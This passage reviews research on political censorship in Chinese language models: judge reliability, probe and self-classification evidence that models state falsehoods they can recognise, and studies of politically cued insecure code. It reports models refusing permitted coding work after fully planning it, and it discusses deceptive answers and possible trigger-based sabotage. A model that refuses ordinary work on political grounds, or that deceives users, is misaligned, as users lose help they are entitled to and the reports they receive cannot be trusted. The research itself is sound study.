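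For factual questions, it is more defensible to list the required facts in advance, as Yang and colleagues did for each photograph. They counted an answer as state-aligned only if it slanted the account relative to the documented record, not just because it agreed with the government. Someone still has to choose the record, but critics can see the list and dispute particular entries.

Judging answers against such a list is hard even for people. Three human experts labelled 200 answers from Yang and colleagues' study. Their agreement was 0.97 on whether an answer was a refusal but only 0.39 on whether it was state-aligned, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

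Most large studies use other language models as judges, and these also make errors. Yang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When either model labelled an answer state-aligned, most of the experts usually agreed, but each model missed more than half of the state-aligned answers that the experts found. Claude labelled 10.9 percent of all answers state-aligned. If its error rates on the 200 answers held for the whole set, the true figure would be about 21 percent.

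Yang and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt their argument that such errors largely cancel out when they compare groups. Chinese models reframed more often than the others by all three sets of labels, but the ratio was 3.2 by Claude's labels and only 1.6 by GPT-5.5's and those of the human majority.

The judges may also share the slant they are supposed to detect. Osmonbekov reports that in the Nature study of state media, people rated Claude Opus's Chinese answers as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English ones 88 percent of the time. A judge with that slant might overlook official framing in Chinese text. Limiting models to yes-or-no answers makes scoring easier, but when Ozerov tried it, the results sometimes changed substantially and models more often reasoned about which answer the tester expected.

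Some of the most quoted figures combine different failures. The Decoder reported that five Chinese models repeated or failed to correct false pro-Chinese claims 60 percent of the time in an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. That figure counts both wrong answers and dodged questions, so it doesn't show how often the models stated something false. The Taiwan benchmark likewise treats a complete refusal and an endorsement of Beijing's position as the same failure. Ozerov's charts let readers choose whether a refusal counts as neutral, as fully pro-China or not at all, and a model that refuses often could rank much higher or lower depending on that choice.

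Results for the GLM models show how much scoring can matter. GLM 5.2 wrote nearly all the posts critical of China that Quelle and colleagues requested. Mendès France, who counted propaganda and refusals together, reported a combined rate of 47 percent in English and 64 percent in Chinese for the GLM model that Mistral offers. The model versions and questions also differed, so these results don't contradict one another, and none of them is a general censorship rate for GLM.

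Omissions would distort a combined score even more. In Yang and colleagues' study, 85 percent of answers lacked an expected fact or contained an error, mostly because the models described a photograph without explaining its history. In Chinese, the American and French models failed this test 92 percent of the time and the Chinese models 84 percent. A score that counted every omission as censorship would have made the American and French models look more censored than the Chinese ones.

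## When a controlled model says something false, does it know better?

Accuracy scores don't distinguish a model that never learned the facts from one whose developer trained it to deny them. To show that a false answer is dishonest, researchers look for signs that the model did learn the facts. It may answer correctly on another attempt, classify the false answer as false when shown the text, or have internal activity that differs between true and false statements.

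Each sign can mislead. A model can reach a correct answer by luck, and it can label a text false just because the text sounds like propaganda. The March 2026 study by Casademunt and colleagues is especially useful because it looked for all three signs in the same models.

### Ninety questions that Qwen answers badly

Casademunt and colleagues chose 12 subjects that China censors, including the Great Leap Forward, Falun Gong, Taiwan, COVID and Xi Jinping. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions about each, 960 in all. Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, answered every question five times, and an OpenAI model scored the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test.

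To list what a good answer should contain, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini, an American model, answer each question 20 times, and they broke its answers into single claims. One claim was that Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China in 1996. They dropped any claim that appeared fewer than three times and had a Google model check the rest, which left more than 1,500 reference facts.

Each tested model then answered every question ten times. The Google model gave each answer an "honesty score" from 0 to 100 and recorded whether it mentioned, omitted or contradicted each reference fact. Despite its name, the score measures how accurate and complete an answer is, so a model that had learned nothing about Falun Gong would also score close to zero. The evidence of dishonesty is how much the scores improved without anyone giving the model the missing facts.

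Some methods for drawing out better answers changed only the prompt, for instance by placing truthful answers on unrelated subjects before the question. Others changed the model's weights or internal activity. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Condition | Honesty score | Reference facts mentioned | Answers contradicting a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Unchanged | 94 | 82% | 4% |
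| Qwen3-32B | Unchanged | 43 | 45% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B | Honesty training | 52 | 55% | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | Example answers | 66 | 72% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Unchanged | 17 | 14% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Honesty training | 40 | 52% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Example answers | 26 | 34% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Unchanged | 15 | 15% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Example answers | 77 | 74% | 13% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Unchanged | 27 | 25% | 44% |
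| MiniMax-M2.5 | Example answers | 75 | 62% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Unchanged | 27 | 25% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Example answers | 51 | 45% | 31% |

R1 changed the most, going from mentioning 15 percent of the facts to 74 percent, even though the example answers were its own replies to general-knowledge questions and contained nothing about Tibet or Tiananmen Square. The researchers also pooled each model's ten answers to a question and counted a fact as mentioned if more answers stated it correctly than contradicted it. By that measure R1 rose from 26 to 92 percent. A model is unlikely to guess the year in which Li Hongzhi left China or the name of the manifesto that led to Liu Xiaobo's arrest, so luck can't explain the rise.

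Sample answers also show some real ignorance. When asked how Liu's relatives fared after his Nobel Prize, an unmodified Qwen3-32B denied in one reply that they had faced any special restrictions, but wrote in another that family members "were often monitored". After the researchers loosened the control, many replies described the house arrest of Liu's wife, Liu Xia, but they often got her name wrong, calling her Zhang Lili, Wang Jie and Zhu Yu, among other names. The denial contradicts something the model can state, while the wrong names look like guesses by a model that learned the outline of the story but few of the details.

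These scores don't measure how often models lie in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of their questions. A false answer scored 0 and a refusal 50, so this selection favoured questions that drew falsehoods over those that drew refusals. With only five answers per question, some questions probably made the list because Qwen3-32B happened to answer them unusually badly. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable, because every condition used the same 90 questions. But they provide little evidence about obscure events, since GPT-5.2 was told to ask about the best-known aspects of each subject.

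### Honesty training on other subjects

One method was to fine-tune Qwen on examples of honesty unrelated to China. In the examples that worked best, an assistant gives an answer, which may be deceptive, and the user asks whether it was fully honest and unbiased. Qwen learns to imitate an accurate reply to that follow-up question. In a similar dataset, an assistant posing as a mechanic tells a driver not to worry about grinding brakes and then has to admit that this was misleading.

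After the training, the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, correctly gave 73 percent of all the reference facts over ten answers per question, up from 26 percent. For example, when asked about restrictions on Tibetan Buddhism before the training, it said that religious activities in Tibet proceed normally. Afterwards it described long-standing restrictions and covered 22 of the reference facts. Qwen3-32B improved much less, and the share of its answers that contradicted a fact fell by four percentage points, which could be chance.

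Teaching the model to admit that it had given bad car advice also improved its political answers, which suggests that its truthfulness about cars and about Tibet depends partly on something shared. If Alibaba had installed the political answers as a separate set of rules, those lessons should not have affected them.

However, fine-tuning may weaken political training whatever the new examples contain. Casademunt and colleagues tested this with Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers not designed to teach honesty. Training on Alpaca also made the models more truthful, though less so than the best honesty data. When they replaced Alpaca's answers with new ones from DeepSeek-V3.2, the trained models did no better than before, or slightly worse.

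The DeepSeek result is evidence against the idea that extra training simply wears away the controls, because any extra training should then have helped. It also raises the possibility, which the researchers mention, that the original Alpaca answers moved Qwen towards Western values because they came from a Western model. That can't explain why the honesty data worked, since Qwen3-32B wrote those examples. A general tendency towards honesty therefore remains a good explanation for part of the gain, though a tentative one, because the comparison of datasets used only the ten tuning questions.

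Telling the models to be honest worked less well. Qwen3-32B still contradicted a fact in 35 percent of its answers when its system prompt called honesty the highest priority. The best prompt for the smaller model told it to act as a neutral encyclopedia. This raised its honesty score by only three points and doubled its refusal rate to 35 percent.

General honesty training made Qwen more truthful about politics, but training a model to state political falsehoods may not make it less honest about other things.

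### Recognising its own false answers

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the models to judge their own earlier answers. In one version of the test, the prompt presented the answer as another model's and asked whether it was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. In the other, the researchers continued the conversation and asked the model whether its last response contained inaccurate or biased statements. They left out answers that their measures could not clearly classify as truthful or untruthful.

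| Judge | Qwen3-32B: untruthful answers caught | Qwen3-32B: truthful answers wrongly flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: untruthful answers caught | Qwen3-VL-8B: truthful answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90% | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| Same model, answer presented as another's | 81% | 8% | 96% | 29% |
| Same model, asked about its last response | 78% | 27% | 21% | 52% |

The researchers scored each judge by averaging the share of untruthful answers it caught and the share of truthful answers it passed, so random guessing would score 50 percent. Qwen3-32B scored 86 percent on its own answers when they appeared to come from another model, compared with 92 percent for GPT-4.1 mini. In the same comparison on the smaller Qwen's answers, that model scored 83 percent and GPT-4.1 mini scored 96 percent. GPT-4.1 mini had an advantage because the reference facts came from its own answers.

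This is hard to reconcile with the idea that political training replaced the truth in the models' weights. A model that represented the official account as true should have approved of answers that repeated it. Alibaba's control seems to change what Qwen tells users but leave much of its ability to assess the same statements intact. Its political falsehoods are therefore fairly separate from its judgement of truth, even though honesty training on other subjects can reduce them.

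The smaller model flagged 96 percent of the untruthful answers when the prompt attributed them to another model, but only 21 percent when the prompt presented them as its own. When asked about its own answers, it flagged truthful ones more often than untruthful ones. Attribution may not explain the whole gap, because only the prompt about another model mentioned evasion.

Self-classification can overstate what a model knows. The "untruthful" group included answers that left out most of the facts without contradicting any, and a model could flag these as evasive or biased just from their official tone. For example, Qwen3-32B could reject a paragraph about the government's constant concern for its citizens without knowing what happened to Liu Xia.

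Automated grading adds some uncertainty. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters. Casademunt and colleagues used an AI grader both to check answers against a list of facts and to give a general impression, though the fact check leaves less room for that error.

### Measuring truth inside the model

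Researchers also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They often train a probe, a small classifier that separates the activations in one kind of case from those in another. If a probe trained on falsehoods unrelated to politics also detects political ones, the model probably represents both kinds similarly.

Casademunt and colleagues trained probes on 306 pairs of conversations that contained the same true statement. In one conversation in each pair, the user had asked for accurate information, and in the other for false information. On the political answers, the probes scored 71 percent for Qwen3-32B and 83 percent for the smaller model, on the same scale as the self-classification test. But the probes did little better than chance on true and false answers about common misconceptions, so they may be detecting something other than falsehood in the political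 answers, such as a change of style.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) reports much stronger results on the same 90 questions. The team trained more powerful probes on about 163,000 conversations, mostly ones in which the text itself showed which statements were false. They tested the probes on answers from Kimi K3 and five sizes of Qwen3.5. For each answer, the probe read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the model had responded truthfully.

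Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. Every type of probe scored at least 0.98 on five of the six models. On the sixth, the smallest Qwen, with 2 billion parameters, scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared how likely each model was to answer "No" and "Yes" to the follow-up question. For Kimi K3, this comparison separated the true and false answers perfectly. For the Qwen models, it scored between 0.70 and 0.96, so the probes usually revealed more than the model's own reply.

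The test was easier than those scores suggest, because it included only answers that an AI judge rated as almost certainly false or almost certainly truthful. This excluded 81 to 92 percent of each model's answers. For some models, the truthful answers came from as few as two questions, so a probe could have raised its score by detecting a question's subject instead of whether the answer was true. Clearly false answers were also uncommon, making up 10.7 percent of the smallest Qwen's answers and less than 4 percent of those from the two largest.

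Probes can also score well just by memorising their training data. Frank trained probes to distinguish politically sensitive prompts from neutral ones in nine models, and every probe scored 100 percent. Probes for food and technology also scored 100 percent in the models where Frank tried them, and so did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. With only 48 prompts and thousands of numbers for each, a probe can memorise any division of the prompts. Casademunt, Hollinsworth and their colleagues avoided this problem by testing their probes on material outside the training data.

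Frank's better evidence comes from altering the models. Frank removed the part of the activations associated with political sensitivity in four small models, three of them Chinese. Three of the four then gave accurate answers without being given any facts. The fourth often described the wrong historical events, apparently because its political control and factual knowledge were harder to separate.

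A probe's output is only indirect evidence of what a model believes, however well the probe scores. Cooney and Africa (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four kinds of lie detector on models with up to a trillion parameters and concluded that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about models' beliefs. The later probes in *Telling FIBS* performed better, but nobody has an independent way to check what Kimi K3 represents as true about Tiananmen Square.

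### Lying or playing a part?

The argument that a controlled model is dishonest assumes that the model has its own account of events. But language models can write as a climate scientist or as someone who thinks climate change is a hoax, and fine-tuning teaches them to write as a particular character, the helpful assistant. Perhaps Alibaba's assistant is a character who speaks for the Chinese government, and its denials are not lies, just as an actor's lines are not.

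This is a strong objection to many experiments on AI deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers often get a model to deceive by placing it in a fictional scenario. The model may then treat the scenario as an instruction to play a deceptive character, without aiming to mislead anyone. But Casademunt and colleagues gave the unmodified Qwen models no such scenario and asked them plain questions, as any user might. Someone who asks Qwen about Liu Xia also has no reason to expect a performance, unlike an actor's audience.

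Role-play is a more serious problem for the probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 answers to factual questions. Three models gave the answers while playing 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Many probes failed to flag the characters' false statements, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same description of the character. Some probes detected whether a model was following instructions, or how likely a phrase was, rather than whether a statement was true. The probes that Casademunt and colleagues trained may share this weakness, because their training pairs differed only in the instruction.

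von Klinski and colleagues also propose a definition that would settle the matter for most models. An answer is a lie if it contradicts the default belief, which they define as what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. Applied to Qwen, this gives an odd result, because the ordinary assistant is the one that issues the denials. Whether those denials are lies then depends on whether political training counts as an incentive. Hollinsworth and colleagues take the opposite approach: if training puts pressure on a model to say something, researchers should remove that pressure before deciding what the model believes. Their approach is more useful for judging political controls. Otherwise, a developer could make a falsehood honest just by training the assistant to repeat it every time.

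A related objection is that fine-tuning rewards the official account, so the model may have learned that account as the right answer. The best evidence against this is self-classification, in which both Qwen models rejected most of their own untruthful answers when those answers appeared to be someone else's. Fine-tuning seems to have changed what the models say more than what they treat as true.

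The models' written reasoning is consistent with this interpretation. Qiu and colleagues found that R1's reasoning sometimes included sensitive subjects that its answers left out. In one of the replies about Liu Xiaobo's family, Qwen3-32B wrote that it was possible "the question is intended to smear the image of the country", which concerns whether to answer rather than what happened to the family. This is only supporting evidence, because a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer.

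The role-play objection can also be made in reverse. The official account may be Qwen's own, and the truthful answers may come from a character that the researchers brought out. Some of the most effective methods did have the model write as a less biased system, and the self-classification prompt mentioned that the researcher was testing a model for lies, which might have encouraged a critical verdict. But the models could also answer truthfully without playing another character. Qwen3-32B sometimes gave correct answers with no special prompt, and the example answers that worked so well on R1 were R1's own.

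If lying requires an intention to deceive, these experiments can't show whether the answers were lies, because none of them measured intention. Many of the larger models' denials of well-known events are probably dishonest in the narrower sense, which doesn't involve intention. Ignorance better explains the invented names in answers about Liu Xia. It is also a plausible explanation for some of the smallest Qwen's false answers, because the probes did not reliably distinguish truth from falsehood in that model.

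## Do political cues make a model's unrelated work worse?

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, even though the programs had nothing to do with politics. If the finding is right, political content controls can damage work unrelated to the subjects they cover. Ordinary coding benchmarks would miss this damage because their prompts are unlikely to mention those subjects.

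Two more companies have since reported similar effects in other Chinese models. Like CrowdStrike, both sell products or services that such findings help to promote. Two outside researchers tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result and could not.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test with 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. The plainest version described the model only as a helpful assistant that generates code. The others added a client, a place or a group, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike used R1's published weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's website could have affected the results.

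Another AI model graded the security of each program from 1 to 5. To check its grades, a person at CrowdStrike also graded 85 of the answers, and the two agreed in 91 percent of cases on whether the code was vulnerable.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of its answers to the plain prompt, and in 27.2 percent when the prompt included the detail that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or a relative increase of 43 percent (8.2 / 19), which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%".

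Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, few enough for chance to matter. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary from one repeat of the test to the next, is

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.0375, or 3.75 points.

The rise is therefore about 2.2 standard errors. In a single planned comparison, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. But CrowdStrike had 120 altered prompts to compare with the plain one, and even if none of them had an effect, about two would probably look at least this much worse. All 120 also share one baseline, so if R1 did unusually well by chance with the plain prompt, every other prompt would look worse. The independence assumption is also rough, because five answers to the same task tend to resemble one another.

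The plain prompt may also be the wrong comparison. The Washington Post had reported some of CrowdStrike's figures in September, and Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* repeats them. When a prompt asked for code for an industrial control system and named no place or group, 22.8 percent of the answers had flaws. If both reports describe the same test, mentioning control systems accounted for nearly half of the 8.2-point rise. Mentioning Tibet would then account for the other 4.4 points, a difference of 1.1 standard errors that could easily be chance.

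The largest published increase was for the Islamic State, from 22.8 percent to 42.1 percent. The higher figure probably leaves out refusals, since no whole number of answers out of 250 gives 42.1 percent. R1 refused 61 percent of those requests, which would leave about 98 programs. Even with that smaller sample, the difference is more than three standard errors, so the effect is probably real. But the Islamic State isn't a specifically Chinese taboo, and Western models refuse these requests entirely.

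CrowdStrike says that mentioning Falun Gong, the Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but it gives an exact rate only for the Tibetan control system. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (2025), a newsletter published by Lawfare, Tom Uren suspected that the company had picked its most striking case and that the others were milder.

CrowdStrike could settle much of this with data it already has. It could publish the rates for all 121 prompts and the number of refusals for each, then pool the prompts that mention Tibet and compare them with the same prompts without Tibet. Ten such prompts would give 2,500 answers and cut the chance error in the Tibet figure to under one point. The results for Western models would be just as useful. CrowdStrike sent them the same prompts but published only their results for prompts with no added words. If their code also got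 worse when the client was Tibetan, Chinese political training could not be the reason.

A follow-up test had more dramatic results but was less informative. CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur group. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but anyone could open that page without logging in. Each time the request was repeated, the site had severe flaws, and 35 percent of the sites stored passwords insecurely. Sites for a football fan club had milder flaws. CrowdStrike doesn't state how many sites it requested, and the prompt contained several political cues, so nobody can tell which of them mattered.

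CrowdStrike sells protection against cyberattacks, and its post ends with an advertisement for its main product.

### Refusals after a full plan

The refusals are a larger effect, and measuring them doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it.

R1's written reasoning shows that it could have done the work. Before refusing, it produced a detailed plan, often with system requirements and code snippets. Sometimes the reasoning mentioned that Falun Gong was a sensitive group and that helping might be against policy, then settled on focusing on the technical request. R1 still answered with a one-line apology. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch".

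Ordinary fine-tuning could produce the same behaviour without the separate mechanism that the name suggests. R1 writes its reasoning and its answer with the same weights, one fragment of text at a time. If DeepSeek's training examples often paired Falun Gong with a stock refusal, R1 would be likely to begin its answer with an apology, whatever its reasoning contained.

R1 usually refuses political questions in a different way. Naseh and colleagues found that its censored answers skip the reasoning. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 and calls it "thought suppression". When the researchers forced the model to stop reasoning immediately on 100 harmless requests, it refused only three, so missing reasoning alone doesn't produce many refusals. The coding refusals are closer to what Qiu and colleagues observed.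 For nearly all of the 99 most heavily censored topics in their data, R1's reasoning contained more of the prompt's keywords than its answer did.

When a model refuses in this way, the user gets no program, just as if the model lacked the skill to write it, but the user can at least see the refusal, unlike a hidden security flaw.

### A failed replication

Kroiz and Singh, two researchers in the MATS training programme for AI safety, wanted to study CrowdStrike's effect and first had to reproduce it. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, they describe four approaches:

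- They copied CrowdStrike's method on a smaller scale, with 20 tasks, two of its political cues and a neutral control, and five runs of each. An AI judge graded the code from 1 to 5.
- They replaced the grades with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws, such as whether an attacker could slip commands into a database query.
- They tested whether the cues made R1 worse at programming in general, using problems from LiveCodeBench and bug-fixing tasks of their own.
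- They ran the cues on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a test that CrowdStrike had helped to create. It grades by static analysis, in which a program scans code for known flaws without running it.

None of the four showed a noticeable difference between the political cues and the control.

The first test was too small to provide much evidence. With only 100 answers per condition, a real rise from 19 to 27 percent would reach statistical significance less than a third of the time. The judge also rated 85 percent of R1's programs vulnerable even without a political cue, which left little room for that rate to rise. The same change in odds that raises 19 percent to 27 would raise 85 percent only to about 90. One commenter at first suspected the grader was at fault, but after reading the programs agreed that R1's code was that insecure.

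The static-analysis test is better evidence because it was larger and didn't rely on an AI judge. Assuming 282 answers per condition and a baseline like CrowdStrike's, it had about a two-in-three chance of detecting an effect as large as CrowdStrike's. Kroiz and Singh warn that they had no background in security and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its experiment. Their results make a large effect across many kinds of code unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one.

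They had trouble reproducing the refusals as well. In the bug-fixing tasks, they told R1 that it worked for a company that promoted Falun Gong's ideology and wanted to take over its Chinese competitors. R1 fixed the bugs anyway, and began to refuse only when they added that the company was affiliated with "a Falun Gong terrorist group". Repairing existing code may trigger fewer refusals than writing new programs, so CrowdStrike's 45 percent refusal rate may not apply to all work that mentions Falun Gong.

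### Coding for the US government

In May 2026, Booz Allen, a large American government contractor, tested newer models with a different main question: whether Chinese models write worse code when the client is the US government. *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The technical appendix lists eight coding tasks and 27 cues, including four harmless ones such as a local restaurant. Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, and it attributes the shortfall to refusals. Refusals alone probably can't explain why 70 percent of runs went unscored, because the five models refused an average of 35 percent of the time even on tasks chosen to provoke refusals. In some runs, the model had to find flaws in existing code, which may have left nothing to score.

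Because some runs are missing, the remaining ones may not be comparable. If a model refuses the harder requests from one client and accepts them from another, the two sets of programs will differ in difficulty. Each model also has only about 200 scored runs on average, spread over many tasks and cues.

The changes in the table are relative to a neutral prompt. Fox News reports these changes for the Chinese models. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* lists the refusal rates, which come from a separate set of mock US government tasks about China.

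| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government client | Refusals of US government tasks concerning China |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Only Qwen3-Coder changed a great deal. Booz Allen doesn't publish a margin of error or the number of programs behind its 130 percent figure, and it repeated its key tests at most 15 times per scenario, so changes of 5 or 20 percent could well be chance. Kimi's code didn't get worse, and Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's. All four Chinese developers work under the same law, so political controls don't inevitably produce this effect.

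Claude's score also moved, by 18 percent in the other direction, and Chinese political training can't be the reason. A model may give security more weight for a government client, or it may write a longer program for an important client, which leaves more places for mistakes. Either would change the score even if the training had no political motive.

Booz Allen's claim about refusals conflicts with its own figures. The company wrote 20 requests for tools that a US agency might want, some concerning China and others Russia. One pair asked for software to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, and Cozy Bear, a Russian one. According to the appendix, every Chinese vendor complied with the requests about Russia and refused those about China "in all cases". Yet the refusal rates for the requests about China ranged from 8 percent, for DeepSeek's model, to 80 percent. The appendix also states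 that every request has two versions, but two of the 11 requests about China, one for an app for Uyghurs abroad and another for a whistleblower app, have no counterpart among the nine about Russia.

Booz Allen doesn't publish refusal rates for the Russian versions, so readers can't measure how many of the refusals were selective. In one case, MiniMax's reasoning included a rule against assistance with "military or warfare activities", which would apply to a Russian target as much as a Chinese one. Many of the requests involved weapons or military operations, so some of its 80 percent refusal rate may be ordinary caution about war.

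Other refusals were clearly political. When DeepSeek V4-Pro was asked to write a web application for a Falun Gong organisation, its reasoning was that the group is banned in China and that it would be better to decline. Kimi's refusals of similar requests cited Chinese law in English. It is less clear where the models ran, because the report mentions both cloud services and local copies, but a Booz Allen representative told Fox News that its team had used the Chinese models online. A filter run by the hosting service could therefore have caused some of the refusals, but not the flaws in the code.

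Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that the evidence did not support the report's stronger claims and that a real government employee was unlikely to name their employer in a prompt. Booz Allen replied that testing with specific context is good practice. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, found the study credible but thought the security difference was "probably not that large in practice". Heim also pointed out that users don't have to name their employer, because coding agents read whole files, and a copyright notice at the top of a file may name the agency that owns it.

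Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and other technology services to the US government. In its report, the company recommends that the government ban Chinese models from its systems and from critical infrastructure, and describes its investment in tools for testing those models.

### One app, hundreds of times

Hirundo's experiment of October 2026 is narrower and better controlled. The company ran a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder on its own machines, according to *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026). It always asked for the same program, a web service where users sign up, log in and store a private secret. It changed only the client in the system prompt.

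Hirundo then ran the finished apps and attacked them with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. An app counted as exploitable only if an attack worked, which is a much firmer standard than an AI judge's grade. Hirundo collected 190 apps for each named client, 380 for neutral prompts (half of which mentioned a football fan club), and 70 for each of three prompts that included security instructions.

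| Comparison | Flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US defence contractor and Chinese defence contractor | Exploitable | 70% and 59% |
| Hong Kong democracy group and neutral client | Any user can read others' secrets | Nearly half and about a third |
| US defence contractor and neutral client, with security instructions | Exploitable | 74% and 59% |

The gap between the two contractors is 11 points, or about 2.3 standard errors. All three gaps were statistically significant in Hirundo's tests. But the three comparisons use different pairs of clients and two kinds of flaw, and many other combinations were possible. Choosing these three after seeing the data would make chance a more likely explanation.

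The choice of task is a bigger limitation. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that Hirundo tried 11 tasks on a small scale and selected the one with the clearest gap. This is a reasonable way to start studying an effect in detail, but it can't show how common the effect is. If the other ten tasks had small or opposite gaps, the average across all 11 could be close to zero. Hirundo also chose the American and Hong Kong clients as extreme cases.

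Hirundo next removed Qwen's political alignment by further training and repeated the test. On the company's own benchmark, the share of answers with censorship or propaganda fell from 46.6 to 4 percent. The three security gaps were no longer significant. Luria says this proves that the vulnerability is in the model's weights and that removing the political alignment fixes it.

There is little doubt that the gaps came from the model's weights, because Hirundo ran it without an outside filter, as CrowdStrike had done with R1. It is harder to establish whether political alignment caused them. The gaps lost statistical significance in the modified model, but that alone doesn't show that they shrank. With 190 apps per client, even a fall in the contractor gap from 11 points to zero would be a change of only about 1.6 standard errors. The fact that all three gaps faded together is stronger evidence.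 In another comparison, however, the modified model still had a significant gap between the US contractor and the neutral client. Hirundo interprets this to mean that the kind of organisation now mattered instead of the country.

Further training of any kind might also have changed the gaps, and the tests of R1's decensored versions have the same problem. In *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the research interesting and wanted more details of how Hirundo had removed the bias.

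For anyone using the model, the baseline rate of insecure code is at least as worrying as the gap between clients. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, notes that most of the apps were insecure even in the best case, so a buyer would need other safeguards for any client. Insecure code is also not limited to Chinese models. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, reported the same general problem in October.

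Hirundo publishes the modified Qwen and sells a service that evaluates and repairs open-weight models. According to the anoni.net article, no outside replication had been found by 1 November.

### What could cause the gaps?

CrowdStrike explains the worse code as an unintended side effect of political training. A model that learns to respond negatively to the subject of Falun Gong might also write worse code when Falun Gong is the client. CrowdStrike suggests that this could be emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data causes much broader bad behaviour. Hirundo's modified model is the best evidence for a political cause, but that evidence is weak.

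Two of the results fit this explanation poorly. Political controls require a model to protect the Chinese government's account of events, which an American defence contractor's password system doesn't threaten. The other poor fit is R1's largest known increase, which was for the Islamic State. CrowdStrike also found that a smaller R1 model, which DeepSeek made by training Llama on R1's answers, often had even more extreme biases than R1. This result could support or weaken the explanation, because the biases may have come from R1's answers or from Llama itself.

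The models may instead have learned the associations from ordinary text. The Washington Post's report, excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, raises the possibility that the training data contains lower-quality code from regions like Tibet. A model trained on that code would then write worse code when Tibet comes up. Text that links a group with crime or violence could have a similar effect, which would explain the Islamic State result without any Chinese political training. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) documents such accidental triggers in code models that nobody had tampered with. In one case, renaming a variable from "id" to "jupyter_eid" made StarCoder describe a function that closes an item as one that opens a project.

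A model may also react to almost any change in its instructions. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) cites several studies in which small differences in wording changed how well models wrote code or handled security. This sensitivity probably explains part of CrowdStrike's result, since the words "industrial control system" alone raised the rate of flaws. It explains Hirundo's result less well, because the two contractor prompts differed only in the country. Still, changing one word can affect the output for reasons unrelated to politics, so a fair test would try a dozen other countries.

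Deliberate sabotage has the least support. Heim cites Anthropic research in which a model learned to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared, so sabotage is technically possible. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, treated CrowdStrike's findings as a sign of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". But CrowdStrike itself thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code, Booz Allen found no backdoors and no proof of intent, and Hirundo acknowledges that its study can't establish whether anyone created the gap deliberately. A saboteur would want a flaw that appears reliably for the intended target, but these models wrote insecure code for everyone and, at most, somewhat more of it for certain clients. Heim also considered deliberate triggers implausible and preferred the side-effect explanation.

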